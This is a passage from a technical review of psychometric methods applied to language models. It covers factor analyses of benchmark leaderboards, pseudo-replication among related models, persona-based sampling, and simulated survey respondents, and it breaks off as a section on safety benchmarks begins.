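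Retaining only one factor is also not strong evidence against a second. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the number of benchmarks, so a large first eigenvalue leaves little for the rest. In Zhu's unadjusted data, the first eigenvalue is 9.53 out of 12, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would have to reach 1.57, nearly two thirds of the remainder, to beat the threshold from random data. Krakauer's first eigenvalue leaves about 0.5 for the other four, so none of them could reach 1, the cutoff in another common rule for keeping factors.

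Krakauer also claims, as the title indicates, that the general factor peaked and then declined as developers began to build specialised reasoning models. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024. Four models are too few to support this claim, because with that number the first component would account for about 60 per cent of the variance on average even if the benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer describes the results as provisional for this reason.

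### Six structures for six benchmarks

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of this kind. It also used the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 4,287 submitted models, but analysed answers to individual questions. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), mixed hard puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), reasoning about long stories (MuSR) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

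Together the benchmarks have about 20,700 questions, far more than there are models, so the full covariance matrix is singular. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted every candidate model to that set, and repeated the process 400 times. They averaged the fit statistics over the draws with a regression that adjusted for each set's difficulty. Because answers were scored as right or wrong, they used tetrachoric correlations and diagonally weighted least squares, and checked the results with a second estimation method from item response theory.

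The six candidate models represent different ideas about what the benchmarks share:

- In the *independent factors* model, each benchmark has its own factor and the factors are uncorrelated. A leaderboard that reports six separate scores comes close to assuming this.
- In the *general factor* model, one factor lies behind every question.
- In the *second-order* model, each benchmark has its own factor, and a general factor produces the correlations among these six.
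- In the *correlated factors* model, the six benchmark factors correlate freely.
- In the *bifactor* model, each question loads on a general factor and also on a specific factor for its benchmark. All seven factors are uncorrelated.
- The *correlated bifactor* model is the same except that the specific factors may correlate with one another.

Hardy and colleagues also tested how well each fitted model predicted answers not used to fit it. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives .50 and perfect prediction gives 1. The RMSEA values below come from the corrected version of the study because an earlier version contained a transcription error.

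| Structure | RMSEA | SRMR | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | .09 | .22 | .95 |
| General factor | .06 | .13 | .90 |
| Second-order | .05 | .12 | .94 |
| Correlated factors | .05 | .12 | .73 |
| Bifactor | .05 | .11 | .95 |
| Correlated bifactor | .04 | .10 | .77 |

Every structure except independent factors meets Hu and Bentler's criterion for RMSEA, including the single general factor. None meets their criteria for SRMR or CFI. The CFI values range from .34 for independent factors to .89 for the correlated bifactor model.

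The low CFI is partly due to the baseline. The reported RMSEA and TLI imply that the baseline's RMSEA was only about .12, below Kenny's limit of .158. The SRMR doesn't use a baseline, though, and a value above .10 means that the correlations the models predict between questions are typically off by .10 or more. Hardy and colleagues warn that large samples can make the RMSEA sensitive to trivially small residuals. In their own data, an RMSEA that is too low seems the more serious problem, because weighted least squares tends to lower it and the residuals are not small.

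Comparing Kearns's models with those of Hardy and colleagues by RMSEA would rank them in the wrong order. Kearns's models have worse RMSEA values (.06 to .09), but their SRMR is below .02, so they reproduce the correlations far more closely. Kearns used maximum likelihood to analyse subtask scores that each average up to 750 questions, which have strong loadings and little noise. Hardy and colleagues analysed single questions with a more lenient method.

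### Prediction of held-out answers

The correlated bifactor model has the best fit on all three indices but the second-worst AUC. Its average error in predicting held-out answers is also second-worst, at .32 compared with .21 for the bifactor model. However, its median error over the draws is .24, level with the best. By this measure, the model evidently predicts about as well as the other models in a typical draw and very badly in some others.

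Hardy and colleagues designed the prediction test to detect *overfitting*, where a flexible model fits chance patterns in the sample that don't recur in new data. Overfitting may not fully explain the results here. The correlated factors model and the second-order model fit equally well and imply nearly the same correlations, but the AUC is .73 for the first and .94 for the second. The correlated factors model has only nine extra parameters, which is very few for several thousand respondents. Both models that predicted poorly let the benchmark factors correlate freely, so the poor prediction might come from how the software estimated each respondent's position on those factors.

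Good prediction doesn't guarantee the right structure either. The independent factors model wrongly assumes that science scores are unrelated to mathematics scores, and it fits the data very poorly, but its AUC is as high as any other model's. A system's answers to other science questions are usually enough to predict whether it will answer a given science question correctly.

Zhu found a similar disagreement between structure and prediction. Parallel analysis showed no separate factor for the economic benchmarks. Zhu then predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks, re-estimating the factors each time without the configurations whose scores were being predicted. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variance in the economic scores, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and it was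 similar for the eight non-economic benchmarks. The average did better than the factors with decision-tree methods, but these were less accurate overall. The twelve benchmarks probably contain more than one dimension, but the additional ones are minor and aren't specifically economic.

### Shuffling the benchmark labels

A structure with more free parameters will usually fit better even if its groups of questions are meaningless. Hardy and colleagues measured this effect with a *permutation control*. In each draw, they shuffled the benchmark labels among the same questions, keeping the number per benchmark fixed, so a "mathematics" factor might cover questions on stories, science and instructions. They then refitted the statistical models. If a model fits well because the benchmarks are real groups, it should fit much worse after shuffling.

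| Structure | RMSEA, true labels | RMSEA, shuffled | CFI, true labels | CFI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | .090 | .105 | .34 | .11 |
| General factor | .059 | (no labels) | .76 | (no labels) |
| Second-order | .054 | .059 | .80 | .78 |
| Correlated factors | .054 | .059 | .80 | .78 |
| Bifactor | .049 | .058 | .84 | .80 |
| Correlated bifactor | .043 | .049 | .89 | .87 |

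Even with shuffled, meaningless labels, the correlated bifactor model in the last row has the same RMSEA as the ordinary bifactor model with true labels, and a better CFI. An evaluator who saw only the shuffled result would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The general factor model is a natural reference point because it does not use the benchmark labels. Compared with it, the correlated bifactor model raises the CFI by .126 with true labels and by .109 with shuffled ones, so about 87 per cent of the gain remains after shuffling. For the bifactor model, the gains are .083 and .037, so a little under half remains. Measured by RMSEA, almost none of the bifactor model's gain remains. Its specific factors therefore seem to capture something real about the benchmarks, while the correlated version's advantage comes mostly from its flexibility.

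With random benchmark labels, the second-order and correlated factors models both have an RMSEA of .059, the same as the general factor model. This makes sense because six random mixtures of questions all measure much the same thing, so their factors become nearly identical. The true labels lower the RMSEA only to .054, so knowing which benchmark a question belongs to helps explain the correlations, but not very much.

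Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor model for the rest of their work because it predicted well and likelihood comparisons favoured it over every simpler structure in all 400 draws. They caution that a good fit doesn't prove the bifactor model describes what is inside the AI models, since bifactor models fitted to human data are known to exaggerate the general factor.

This control takes little work and would work equally well on a battery about behaviour. An evaluator who claims separate factors for facts and flattery in the deference battery could shuffle the eight prompts between the two groups and refit the model. If the correlation between the two factors then rises towards 1 and the fit gets much worse, the original grouping was not arbitrary.

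### Maps of leftover dependence

Even the best structure left many questions more closely related than it implied. To find out where, Hardy and colleagues calculated modification indices, which estimate how much the fit would improve if the residuals of two questions could correlate. They converted each index into an estimated residual correlation and averaged the results over the draws for every pair of benchmarks. A positive average means a structure underestimates how closely the two benchmarks' questions are related, and a negative average means it overestimates this.

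Averaging over 400 sets of questions removes chance patterns that depend on particular questions, so these maps are more trustworthy than a single search through modification indices. It can't remove chance patterns in the sample of models, because mostly the same models answered every set.

All six structures underestimated the relationships between questions from different benchmarks. The clearest overestimate, which appeared across the structures, was between MuSR, which tests story reasoning, and IFEval, which tests instruction following. In a separate analysis, models set up to receive questions in a chat format scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval and 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR. This may explain the overestimate, because if one training practice pushes two scores in opposite directions, a general factor that raises both will predict too strong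 a link between them.

Hardy and colleagues show how an unmeasured habit can produce leftover dependence of this kind. Suppose some models reliably put their answers in the required format and others don't. If this habit has a loading of .4 on one question and .5 on another, it adds .4 × .5, or .20, to their correlation, whatever the questions are about. The modification index reflects the extra correlation but not its cause, so it would look the same if the two questions were near-duplicates.

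The general factor was closely tied to model size. After Hardy and colleagues allowed for differences between contributors and types of training, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of about one unit on the general factor. The factor specific to instruction-following hardly changed with size. It depended on how developers had tuned the model, as one might expect of something closer to a disposition than an ability.

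The choice of score matters to anyone who picks models from the top of a leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor and compared that ranking with the published one. The two rankings agreed well overall, with a rank correlation of .86, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent was also in the top 1 per cent by the general factor.

### Related models counted as separate respondents

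Most entries on the leaderboard are fine-tunes (existing models with some further training), merges (several models combined into one) or compressed copies of a small number of base models. Hardy and colleagues count 54 families among the 4,287 language models in the sample. Treating related models as independent respondents is called *pseudo-replication*.

Exact copies are the simplest case of this problem. Suppose an evaluator gives the eight deference items to 100 unrelated systems, and one factor does explain the answers. The chi-square statistic then averages about 20. If the evaluator instead enters each system ten times, the covariance matrix hardly changes, because the copies repeat the same answers, so the discrepancy F stays the same. But N is now 1,000, and (N − 1)F averages about 200. The evaluator would reject a correct model and report an RMSEA of about .095. Standard errors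 would shrink by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, although the copies contain no new information.

Relatives that merely resemble one another cause a milder version of the same error. Survey statisticians describe it with the *design effect*, the factor by which resemblance increases the sampling variance of an estimate. Assume that the scores are normal, that every family has m members, and that relatives resemble each other equally on all items, with a correlation of ρ. The design effect for a covariance is then

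1 + (m − 1)ρ²

The correlation is squared because a covariance averages products of two scores, and two respondents' products are similar only if both scores are similar. Dividing N by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of unrelated respondents that would give equally precise estimates. For a correct model, the average chi-square equals the degrees of freedom times the design effect.

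The table applies this to 4,281 AI models (the number Hardy and colleagues kept for their later analyses) in 54 families of equal size. The last two columns assume a correct statistical model with 20 degrees of freedom.

| Correlation between relatives | Design effect | Effective sample size | Average chi-square | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | 1.8 | 2,400 | 36 | .014 |
| .3 | 8.0 | 530 | 161 | .041 |
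| .5 | 20.6 | 210 | 411 | .068 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 79 | 54 | 1,586 | .135 |

If related AI models have a correlation of .3 to .5, a perfectly correct structural model would have an RMSEA of .04 to .07. Five of the six structures in the study have values in that range. Some of their misfit could therefore come from treating related AI models as independent, although the high SRMR suggests that the structures also have real faults.

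Hardy and colleagues divided the variation in benchmark scores among architecture, contributor, type of training and other sources. By their figures, two models with the same architecture and generation should correlate at only about .12 on a given benchmark, or about .44 if they also share a contributor. Two fine-tunes of one base model probably correlate more strongly than .12, because each architecture group mixes models of very different sizes. Real families also differ greatly in size, and a few very large families reduce the effective sample size more than families of equal size would.

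Hardy and colleagues discuss pseudo-replication and account for it in their later analyses by including a separate effect for each contributor. Their factor analyses do not include this effect. The bifactor model fit significantly better in every draw, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the likelihood comparisons treat each submission as independent.

Pseudo-replication can distort the factors as well as the precision of the estimates. In an extreme case, half the rows might be variants of one strong base model and half variants of one weak one. The benchmarks on which the strong family scores higher would all correlate positively with one another, and a single factor would fit well, even though the data would contain only one comparison, between two base models.

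The simplest remedy is to keep one row per base model. Zhu did this as a check, which reduced the 96 configurations to 89. The first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5 to 90.2 per cent, and the fall in that share after removing the date trend grew from 14.9 to 24.1 points. The share of the first of three factors is evidently unstable in a sample this small. The improvement in prediction from using several factors hardly changed.

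Discarding rows is wasteful when a family has hundreds of members that differ in interesting ways. An evaluator can keep them and use standard errors and test statistics that allow for clusters of related respondents, as survey researchers do. Held-out tests also need to account for these clusters, because a model is easy to predict if its close relatives were in the data used for fitting. Putting each family entirely in either the fitting data or the test data makes the test harder and shows whether the factors carry over to a base model that wasn't used to estimate them.

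## 2024 to 2026: one AI model answering many times

Distinct base models are scarce, but one model can answer the same questions many times, so many researchers sample a single model hundreds of times and treat each run as a respondent. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, explain that this design assumes a language model resembles a population from which each run draws a member. That might be true, because developers train models on the writing of countless people. But a model might instead resemble one "average" individual, and researchers cannot validate a questionnaire on a single individual.

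### Why separate calls do not correlate

Suppose an evaluator puts the eight deference items to one model, each in its own call, with the same wording and the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). The evaluator does this 1,000 times and enters each set of eight answers as a row. The score on item i in any run is

yᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ

where μᵢ is the model's average score on that item and eᵢ is the random part. The averages are the same in every run, so only the random parts could make two items correlate. But the random parts come from separate calls, so they are independent and their product averages zero:

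cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = average of eᵢeⱼ = 0

The expected correlation is zero however strong the disposition is. Suppose the model gives way 90 per cent of the time on the disputed sum and 90 per cent of the time on the weak poem. In 1,000 runs, it gives way on the sum in about 900, and in about 810 of those (90 per cent) it also gives way on the poem. In the 100 or so runs where it holds firm on the sum, it gives way on the poem in about 90 (also 90 per cent). Knowing one answer doesn't help to predict the other, even though the model is very deferential on both.

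"Run 17" is only the evaluator's label for eight unrelated calls, so shuffling the answers to each item among the 1,000 rows would leave the data just as valid. The factor has no variance, as with a hundred systems that all defer equally, and the disposition shows only in the intercepts.

Fit statistics can easily look good when the items share no common factor. If all the items are unrelated, a one-factor model with loadings of zero reproduces their correlations perfectly, so the chi-square test will rarely reject it and the RMSEA will be close to zero. The CFI is useless here because the baseline model, which assumes uncorrelated items, is correct. An evaluator who reported the RMSEA without the loadings could claim an excellent fit for a factor that doesn't exist.

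### Where the correlations come from

To get correlations, something has to differ between runs and affect more than one item. If s stands for whatever differs, and the calls are still separate, the covariance of two items is the covariance of their averages across the settings of s:

cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = cov(μᵢ(s), μⱼ(s))

Temperature is one possible source of a shared factor. Raising it spreads a model's answers more evenly over the scale, which pulls every average towards the middle. Suppose three items average 9, 8 and 1 out of 10 in the half of the runs that use a low temperature, and 7, 6 and 3 in the half that use a high one. If the random part of each score has a variance of 1, the first two items correlate at .50 and each correlates with the third at −.50. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, with the temperature setting as the factor.

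Personas are a more common choice. The evaluator starts each prompt by describing a character and asks the model to answer as that character. Suppose half the personas are eager to please and average 8 on every deference item, while the other half are blunt and average 2. The persona averages then have a variance of 9. If random variation adds a variance of 4 to each item, every pair of items correlates at 9/13, or .69. One factor again fits perfectly, but it reflects the differences between personas that the evaluator wrote into the prompts.

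Personas don't guarantee a one-factor structure, though. A doctor, a historian and a poet, for example, might each hold firm on different items. Asking each item in a separate call makes the answers independent once the persona is known, but personas can differ in many ways, and the one-factor model requires all these differences to move the answers along a single line. This is a testable prediction about the AI model's behaviour, and it may be wrong.

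The evaluator can also put all the items into one prompt or conversation, so that the model's earlier answers are part of the input for the later ones. This creates correlations even if nothing else varies, but often for reasons other than a latent disposition. Suppose each answer depends only on the one before it, and neighbouring items correlate at .6. Items two places apart then correlate at .36 and items three places apart at .22. For four items in order, the three tetrad products are .36, .13 and .13. A one-factor model requires them to be equal, so it fails. If the first answer instead influences all the later answers equally, one factor will fit well, but it describes how consistent the model is within a conversation.

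### The sample size as a choice

Money and patience limit the sample size (N) in studies of human respondents. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) needed about three hours per AI model to generate 1,000 simulated students with 44 answers each. An evaluator can get a larger sample by running the program longer, for example overnight.

Even a slightly wrong structural equation model fails the chi-square test once N is large enough. When runs are nearly free, the evaluator's choice of when to stop can therefore determine whether the model passes, and a significant chi-square may reflect little more than the number of runs. The RMSEA's confidence interval also narrows as N grows, but the added precision applies only to one AI model under one set of prompts.

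Asking each of 50 personas the same questions a hundred times gives 5,000 rows of data, but the sample still contains only 50 personas. In *The Use of ChatGPT for Personality Research*, De Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) had GPT-4 generate 2,000 personas and answer a ten-item personality questionnaire ten times as each of them. They sensibly averaged the ten repetitions for each persona before the analysis, so N was 2,000, not 20,000.

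### The case for personas

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the strongest case for the design in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave two standard personality questionnaires to five language models from Google's PaLM family and varied the prompt with 50 short persona descriptions. The models rated each item independently, so a shared conversation could not have produced the correlations.

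They then checked *construct validity*, the evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Two questionnaires for the same trait should agree (convergent validity), scores for different traits should agree less (discriminant validity), and each trait should predict the same measures it predicts in people (criterion validity). The largest model, Flan-PaLM 540B, gave reliable and valid measurements on these tests.

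This is better evidence than a good RMSEA. A persona description gives only a few facts about a character, and the questionnaires cover many situations that it doesn't. If changing the persona shifts answers to the extraversion items on two differently worded questionnaires together, and shifts the other traits less, the model's behaviour has a structure that the prompt didn't specify. An evaluator could test deference the same way by writing a second battery and checking whether personas that defer on the first also defer on the second.

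But Peereboom and colleagues object that this kind of study validates *composite scores*, which average all the items for a trait. Averaging assumes that the items measure the same trait, which is what factor analysis tests. Later results on the factor structure are mixed. De Winter and colleagues found a clear structure among their 2,000 personas. In *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) found that GPT-4's traits correlated too strongly with one another and that the usual five factors did not fully emerge. Their more detailed demographic personas gave worse results than generic ones.

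A more basic limit is that the factor describes differences between personas. *EigenBench* (2025) had language models judge one another's answers against a written set of values. In a comparison of several models under several personas, the persona prompt explained 79 per cent of the variance in scores and the underlying model 21 per cent. More extreme personas would explain a larger share. A factor fitted to such data would mostly describe the effects of the persona prompts, which matter to a company that sells role-playing chatbots, but an evaluator who wants to know how the model behaves without a persona needs the variation that comes from the underlying model.

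### A personality questionnaire for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Peereboom and colleagues tested the factor structure directly. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the United Kingdom, and gave the same questionnaires about 400 times to each of three OpenAI models that are now several generations old. One was the HEXACO-60, which has ten items for each of six personality traits, including honesty-humility and extraversion, and the other has 42 items on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. For the models, they put both questionnaires in a single prompt and varied the temperature between 0 and 1 from run to run. Correlations among the models' answers could therefore come from the temperature or the shared prompt.

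| Respondents | N | Confirmatory model of the HEXACO-60 | Dark-trait items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 365 | RMSEA .07, CFI .75, SRMR .08 | Suitable for factor analysis |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 399 | Improper solution | Unsuitable |
| GPT-4 | 387 | No convergence | Unsuitable |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 401 | Not possible: some items never varied | Not possible: some items never varied |

The solution for GPT-3.5 Turbo was improper because some correlations between factors exceeded 1. Non-convergence means the program never found loadings at which the discrepancy stopped falling. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in all 401 runs, so those items had no variance and couldn't correlate with any others.

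The model's fit to the human answers is also mediocre, but the CFI of .75 makes it look worse than it is. The model has 1,695 degrees of freedom and an RMSEA of .07. Together, the CFI and RMSEA imply that the baseline model's RMSEA was only about .14, below Kenny's limit of .158 for interpreting the CFI. An exploratory analysis of the human answers found seven factors instead of six, but most items grouped as the theory predicts.

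Exploratory factor analysis was possible for two GPT models and produced mostly arbitrary factors. In both, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreement counts against the trait, which suggests an answering habit more than a personality. Peereboom and colleagues collected another 401 responses at each of ten fixed temperatures to check whether varying the temperature had caused this, but found no sensible structure at any of them.

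Composite scores alone would have led to different conclusions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, which might have alarmed a safety team. But its runs that scored higher on the dark traits also scored higher on honesty-humility, with correlations of about .41 for all four traits, whereas among people those correlations ran from −.33 to −.57. For GPT-4 they were between −.22 and −.24, in the expected direction, so a check of composite scores would have counted in favour of the questionnaires even though the factor model did not converge.

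Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't measure the same traits in these models, and that the traits may not exist in them at all. The first conclusion is well supported for these models and prompts. The design can't support the second, because every run used the same model without a persona, so a stable trait would have shown up in the averages and not in the correlations. We would therefore expect the factors to be missing whether the model had no personality or a very stable one.

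### Simulated students

Vogelsmeier and colleagues used a questionnaire on how students learn, with 44 items rated from 1 to 7. It is meant to measure intrinsic value, self-efficacy, test anxiety, cognitive strategies and self-regulation. The prompt asked the AI model to invent students, each with a name, country, age and field of study, and to fill in all 44 items for each one, so each row of data represents an invented student.

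The researchers first used public chat interfaces, which returned whole datasets within minutes. The five dimensions in those data were uncorrelated, as they would be if a short program had drawn the ratings at random, so the researchers doubted that the language model had produced the numbers itself. They switched to direct requests for ten students at a time, and the resulting data did show correlations.

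The confirmatory model had the five intended factors. The 44 items have 44 × 45/2 = 990 variances and covariances. The free parameters are 44 loadings, 44 residual variances and 10 correlations among the factors, 98 in total, which leaves 990 − 98 = 892 degrees of freedom.

The fit table doesn't include sample sizes, but they can be calculated from the share of rows with missing answers, because the analysis used only complete rows. For example, Gemini had 882 students after cleaning, and 16.21 per cent of them had missing answers, which leaves 739. With the sample sizes below, the RMSEA formula reproduces all five published values.

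| AI model | Complete rows | Chi-square (892 df) | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 847 | 4,789 | .07 | .83 | .07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 620 | 5,978 | .10 | .71 | .07 |
| Mistral Large | about 472 | 7,431 | .12 | .78 | .08 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 739 | 13,158 | .14 | .81 | .06 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 761 | 13,366 | .14 | .75 | .13 |

No model met more than one of the study's four criteria for good fit. At these sample sizes, a questionnaire of 44 items usually inflates a correct model's chi-square by only about 15 to 30 points, which is too little to explain the result.

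Which AI model did best depends on the fit index. GPT-4o has by far the lowest RMSEA, while Gemini's is close to the highest, but Gemini has the lowest SRMR. This is largely because Gemini's items correlate more strongly, and strong loadings make the RMSEA much more sensitive to the same error. The published figures imply a baseline RMSEA of about .30 for Gemini and .17 for GPT-4o. Vogelsmeier and colleagues judged Gemini the most promising because its answers varied more and its exploratory factors made sense. Of the five AI models, only Gemini and Claude handled reverse-worded items correctly.

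Generating students in batches of ten also means the rows aren't independent, because the AI model can see the earlier students in a batch when it writes the later ones. If students in the same batch correlated at .5, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × .25, or 3.25, and even a correct statistical model would have an average chi-square of about 2,900, more than half of GPT-4o's figure. Nobody has measured this correlation, so the true share could be much smaller. The study also had no human sample for comparison, and human answers to long questionnaires often fit badly too.

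Vogelsmeier and colleagues also tested a four-factor model (896 degrees of freedom) that merges cognitive strategies with self-regulation, as some studies of Chinese students suggest. For four of the AI models, chi-square is between 24 and 65 higher than with five factors. This is well above the critical value of 9.49 for 4 df, so the difference test rejects the four-factor model. For GPT-4o the increase is only 7.5, too small to reject it. But if the estimated misfit is right, about 2,900 complete rows would give an 80 per cent chance of rejecting it, and the researchers could have generated those in a day. RMSEA and CFI are the same to two decimals with four and five factors in all five datasets.

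### When the indices disagree about people

A scale can be useful without a low RMSEA, as a study from Korea illustrates. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared people with simulated respondents on 14 questions about digital skills, such as sending files or scanning for malware. The factor analysis used responses from 6,245 adults in a national survey. The simulated respondents were 1,300 personas played by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

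For the people's answers to the seven questions about personal computers, a one-factor model gave these results:

| Statistic | Value | Hu and Bentler's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 1,029 on 14 df | (none) |
| RMSEA | .108 (90% interval .102 to .113) | Fails |
| CFI | .998 | Passes |
| SRMR | .014 | Passes |

Sampling error can't explain the disagreement among the fit statistics, because the interval for the RMSEA is very narrow. The loadings are between .89 and .95, and loadings that high produce a large RMSEA even when the misfit is small. They also make the baseline model fit so badly, with an RMSEA of about 2, that almost any model compared with it has a CFI near 1. According to the SRMR, the model's correlations typically differ from the observed ones by about .014, which hardly matters in practice.

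The one-factor model still leaves something out, as the chi-square test indicates. Song and Hong found that the items in two pairs were more closely related to each other than one factor implies. One pair is about setting up hardware and the other is about setting up software. Dropping an item from each pair didn't change their main comparisons, so they kept the single score, which seems reasonable.

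Song and Hong asked their simulated respondents each question in a separate request, which contained the persona (a description of a character's age, education, work and family) but no earlier answers. By the derivation above, the answers could correlate only through differences between personas. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that rises with the average correlation between questions, was .944 for the computer questions, compared with .965 for people. With seven questions, an alpha of .944 implies a strong average correlation, about .71.

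However, the distribution of the personas' answers was badly wrong. People chose the lowest category, "not at all", in 21.5 per cent of their answers about computers, while the personas chose it in 0.18 per cent. About 14 per cent of people chose it for all seven questions, but no persona did. Adding information about internet use to the persona descriptions helped only a little. Personas described as not having been online in the past month chose the lowest category in 17 per cent of their answers about computers, compared with 78 per cent for people who had not been online in that time.

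A test developer who relied on the simulated answers would have merged the two lowest categories and added only harder questions. Both decisions would have made the test worse for real people with few skills. Correlations contain no information about averages, so the developer would not have seen the problem in alpha or in a factor model's fit to the correlations.

### Privacy concern and data sharing

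The studies so far use only the measurement part of an SEM. Chen, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, use the structural part as well. They wanted to know whether the values that a language model expresses predict what it would do. In research on people, those who worry about privacy are less willing to share personal data for public health, and those who like to help others are more willing. For each of three sharing outcomes, the structural equation is

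sharing = β₁ × privacy concern + β₂ × prosocialness + remainder

The three outcomes are willingness to sacrifice privacy, acceptance of past sacrifices and willingness to share in future. For each outcome, the coefficient β₁ should be negative and β₂ should be positive.

Chen and colleagues ran ten language models 100 times each at a temperature of 0.7. Each run consisted of three questionnaires, and each new prompt began with a summary of the average scores so far. Because the temperature and instructions were constant, this summary was the only link between one questionnaire and the next. The coefficients therefore describe how the answers about data sharing vary with a few averages in the prompt, and they can't be affected by a tendency that is the same in every run.

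To score each language model, Chen and colleagues divide each coefficient by its standard error to get z, then convert z into a probability p that the coefficient has the expected sign. The loss is −ln p. When the expected sign is negative, a z of −1.5 gives a p of .93 and a loss of .07, while a z of +1 gives a p of .16 and a loss of 1.84. The average loss over the six coefficients is called the Value–Action Alignment Rate, although a lower value means better alignment.

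If sharing had nothing to do with either value, p would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and −ln p would average 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini both score .86, which the study labels "weak alignment", but a model with no relation between values and sharing would often score about the same. The scores of .11 for GPT-4o and .23 for Llama 3 are much harder to explain by chance.

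The score also depends on the number of runs, because z grows with the square root of N. If a weak coefficient of the right sign has z = −0.5 after 100 runs, the loss is .37. After 1,600 runs, z would be about −2 and the loss .02, even though the relation between privacy concern and sharing would be just as weak. Standardised coefficients with confidence intervals would be a better basis for comparing language models.

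Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaires in other orders. These are the average losses ("failed" means that the program could not estimate the SEM):

| Language model | Privacy, prosocial, sharing (main order) | Prosocial, privacy, sharing | Sharing, privacy, prosocial | Sharing, prosocial, privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .11 | .24 | 1.09 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | .22 | failed | .70 | .45 |
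| Llama 3 70B | .23 | .32 | .52 | 1.00 |
| Amazon Titan | .47 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .86 | 2.55 | 2.09 | .34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .86 | failed | 1.08 | failed |
| Mistral 7B | 2.27 | 1.26 | .80 | .73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.91 | 1.20 | .95 | .98 |
| GPT-4 | failed | failed | failed | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | failed | 1.19 | 1.86 | failed |

The study describes its conclusions as stable as long as the sharing questions come last. That holds for GPT-4o and roughly for Llama 3, but between the first two columns GPT-3.5 Turbo's score triples, Qwen3's falls by three quarters, and GPT-4 Turbo goes from strong alignment to no estimate. When the sharing questions come first, the summary passes information from sharing to values, while the SEM still treats values as the cause, so it isn't surprising that the good scores get worse.

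Qwen3's 4.91 comes mostly from one coefficient with a loss of 20.3. In the main order, runs with higher ratings for privacy concern also had clearly higher ratings for willingness to share data in future. Chen and colleagues interpret this as misalignment, but the same pattern would appear if Qwen3 tended to rate everything high in some runs and low in others.

For GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, the SEM failed in the main order because the answers either hardly varied or duplicated one another. Chen and colleagues rightly don't count this failure as evidence for or against a latent disposition. It means that a very consistent language model can be impossible to assess by this method.

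### Structure between individuals and within one

It matters whether a model resembles a population or an individual because the two may not have the same structure. The Dutch psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004) that they generally don't. Psychologists find factors by comparing many people at one time, then use them to describe what happens inside a single person. This is legitimate only if the process is *ergodic*, meaning that every individual follows the same statistical process and that process doesn't change over time. People rarely meet both conditions.

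Suppose three AI systems have average scores of 2, 5 and 8 for deference on facts, and the same averages for flattery. The two tendencies correlate perfectly across systems. But each system might flatter more in conversations where it has just corrected the user, perhaps to soften the correction. If flattery rises by one point for every point that deference on facts falls, the correlation within each system is −1. An evaluator comparing systems would then find one disposition, while an evaluator comparing conversations with one system would find a trade-off, and each would be right about their own data.

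Separate calls are an extreme case. A fixed model with a fixed prompt doesn't change over time, but different models have different averages, so the first condition fails. Correlations within each model are zero, while correlations between models can be arbitrarily strong. Leaderboard data can therefore show strong general factors even when repeated runs of one model show none.

Molenaar's argument also weakens one reply from Peereboom and colleagues. They suggest that even if a language model is like an individual, honesty and the dark traits should still correlate negatively across its runs, as they do across people. But the human correlation describes how people differ from one another. It doesn't predict how one person's answers vary from day to day, let alone how one model's answers vary from run to run.

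An evaluator should choose respondents to fit the claim being tested. A claim that some AI systems are generally more deferential than others requires data from many systems that are not closely related. For a claim that one system's deference rises and falls together across items, each row of data should be a conversation with that system, and the conversations should differ as real ones do, such as in who the user is and what has already happened. Personas can supply some of that variety if they resemble actual users. An evaluator who only wants to know how often a system defers can make a few hundred separate calls per item and does not need a factor model.

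## 2026: factor models of safety benchmarks and alignment scenarios

In 2026 several research groups applied factor analysis to safety tests, with each AI model as a row of data, as earlier researchers had done with ability tests. They wanted to know whether models that behave well on one kind of safety prompt also behave well on the others, as they would if safety were one disposition. Two of the studies seem to contradict each other. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reports a general alignment factor behind 37 behaviours, while *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that no single factor could account for scores on eight safety benchmarks.

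### The two-parameter model

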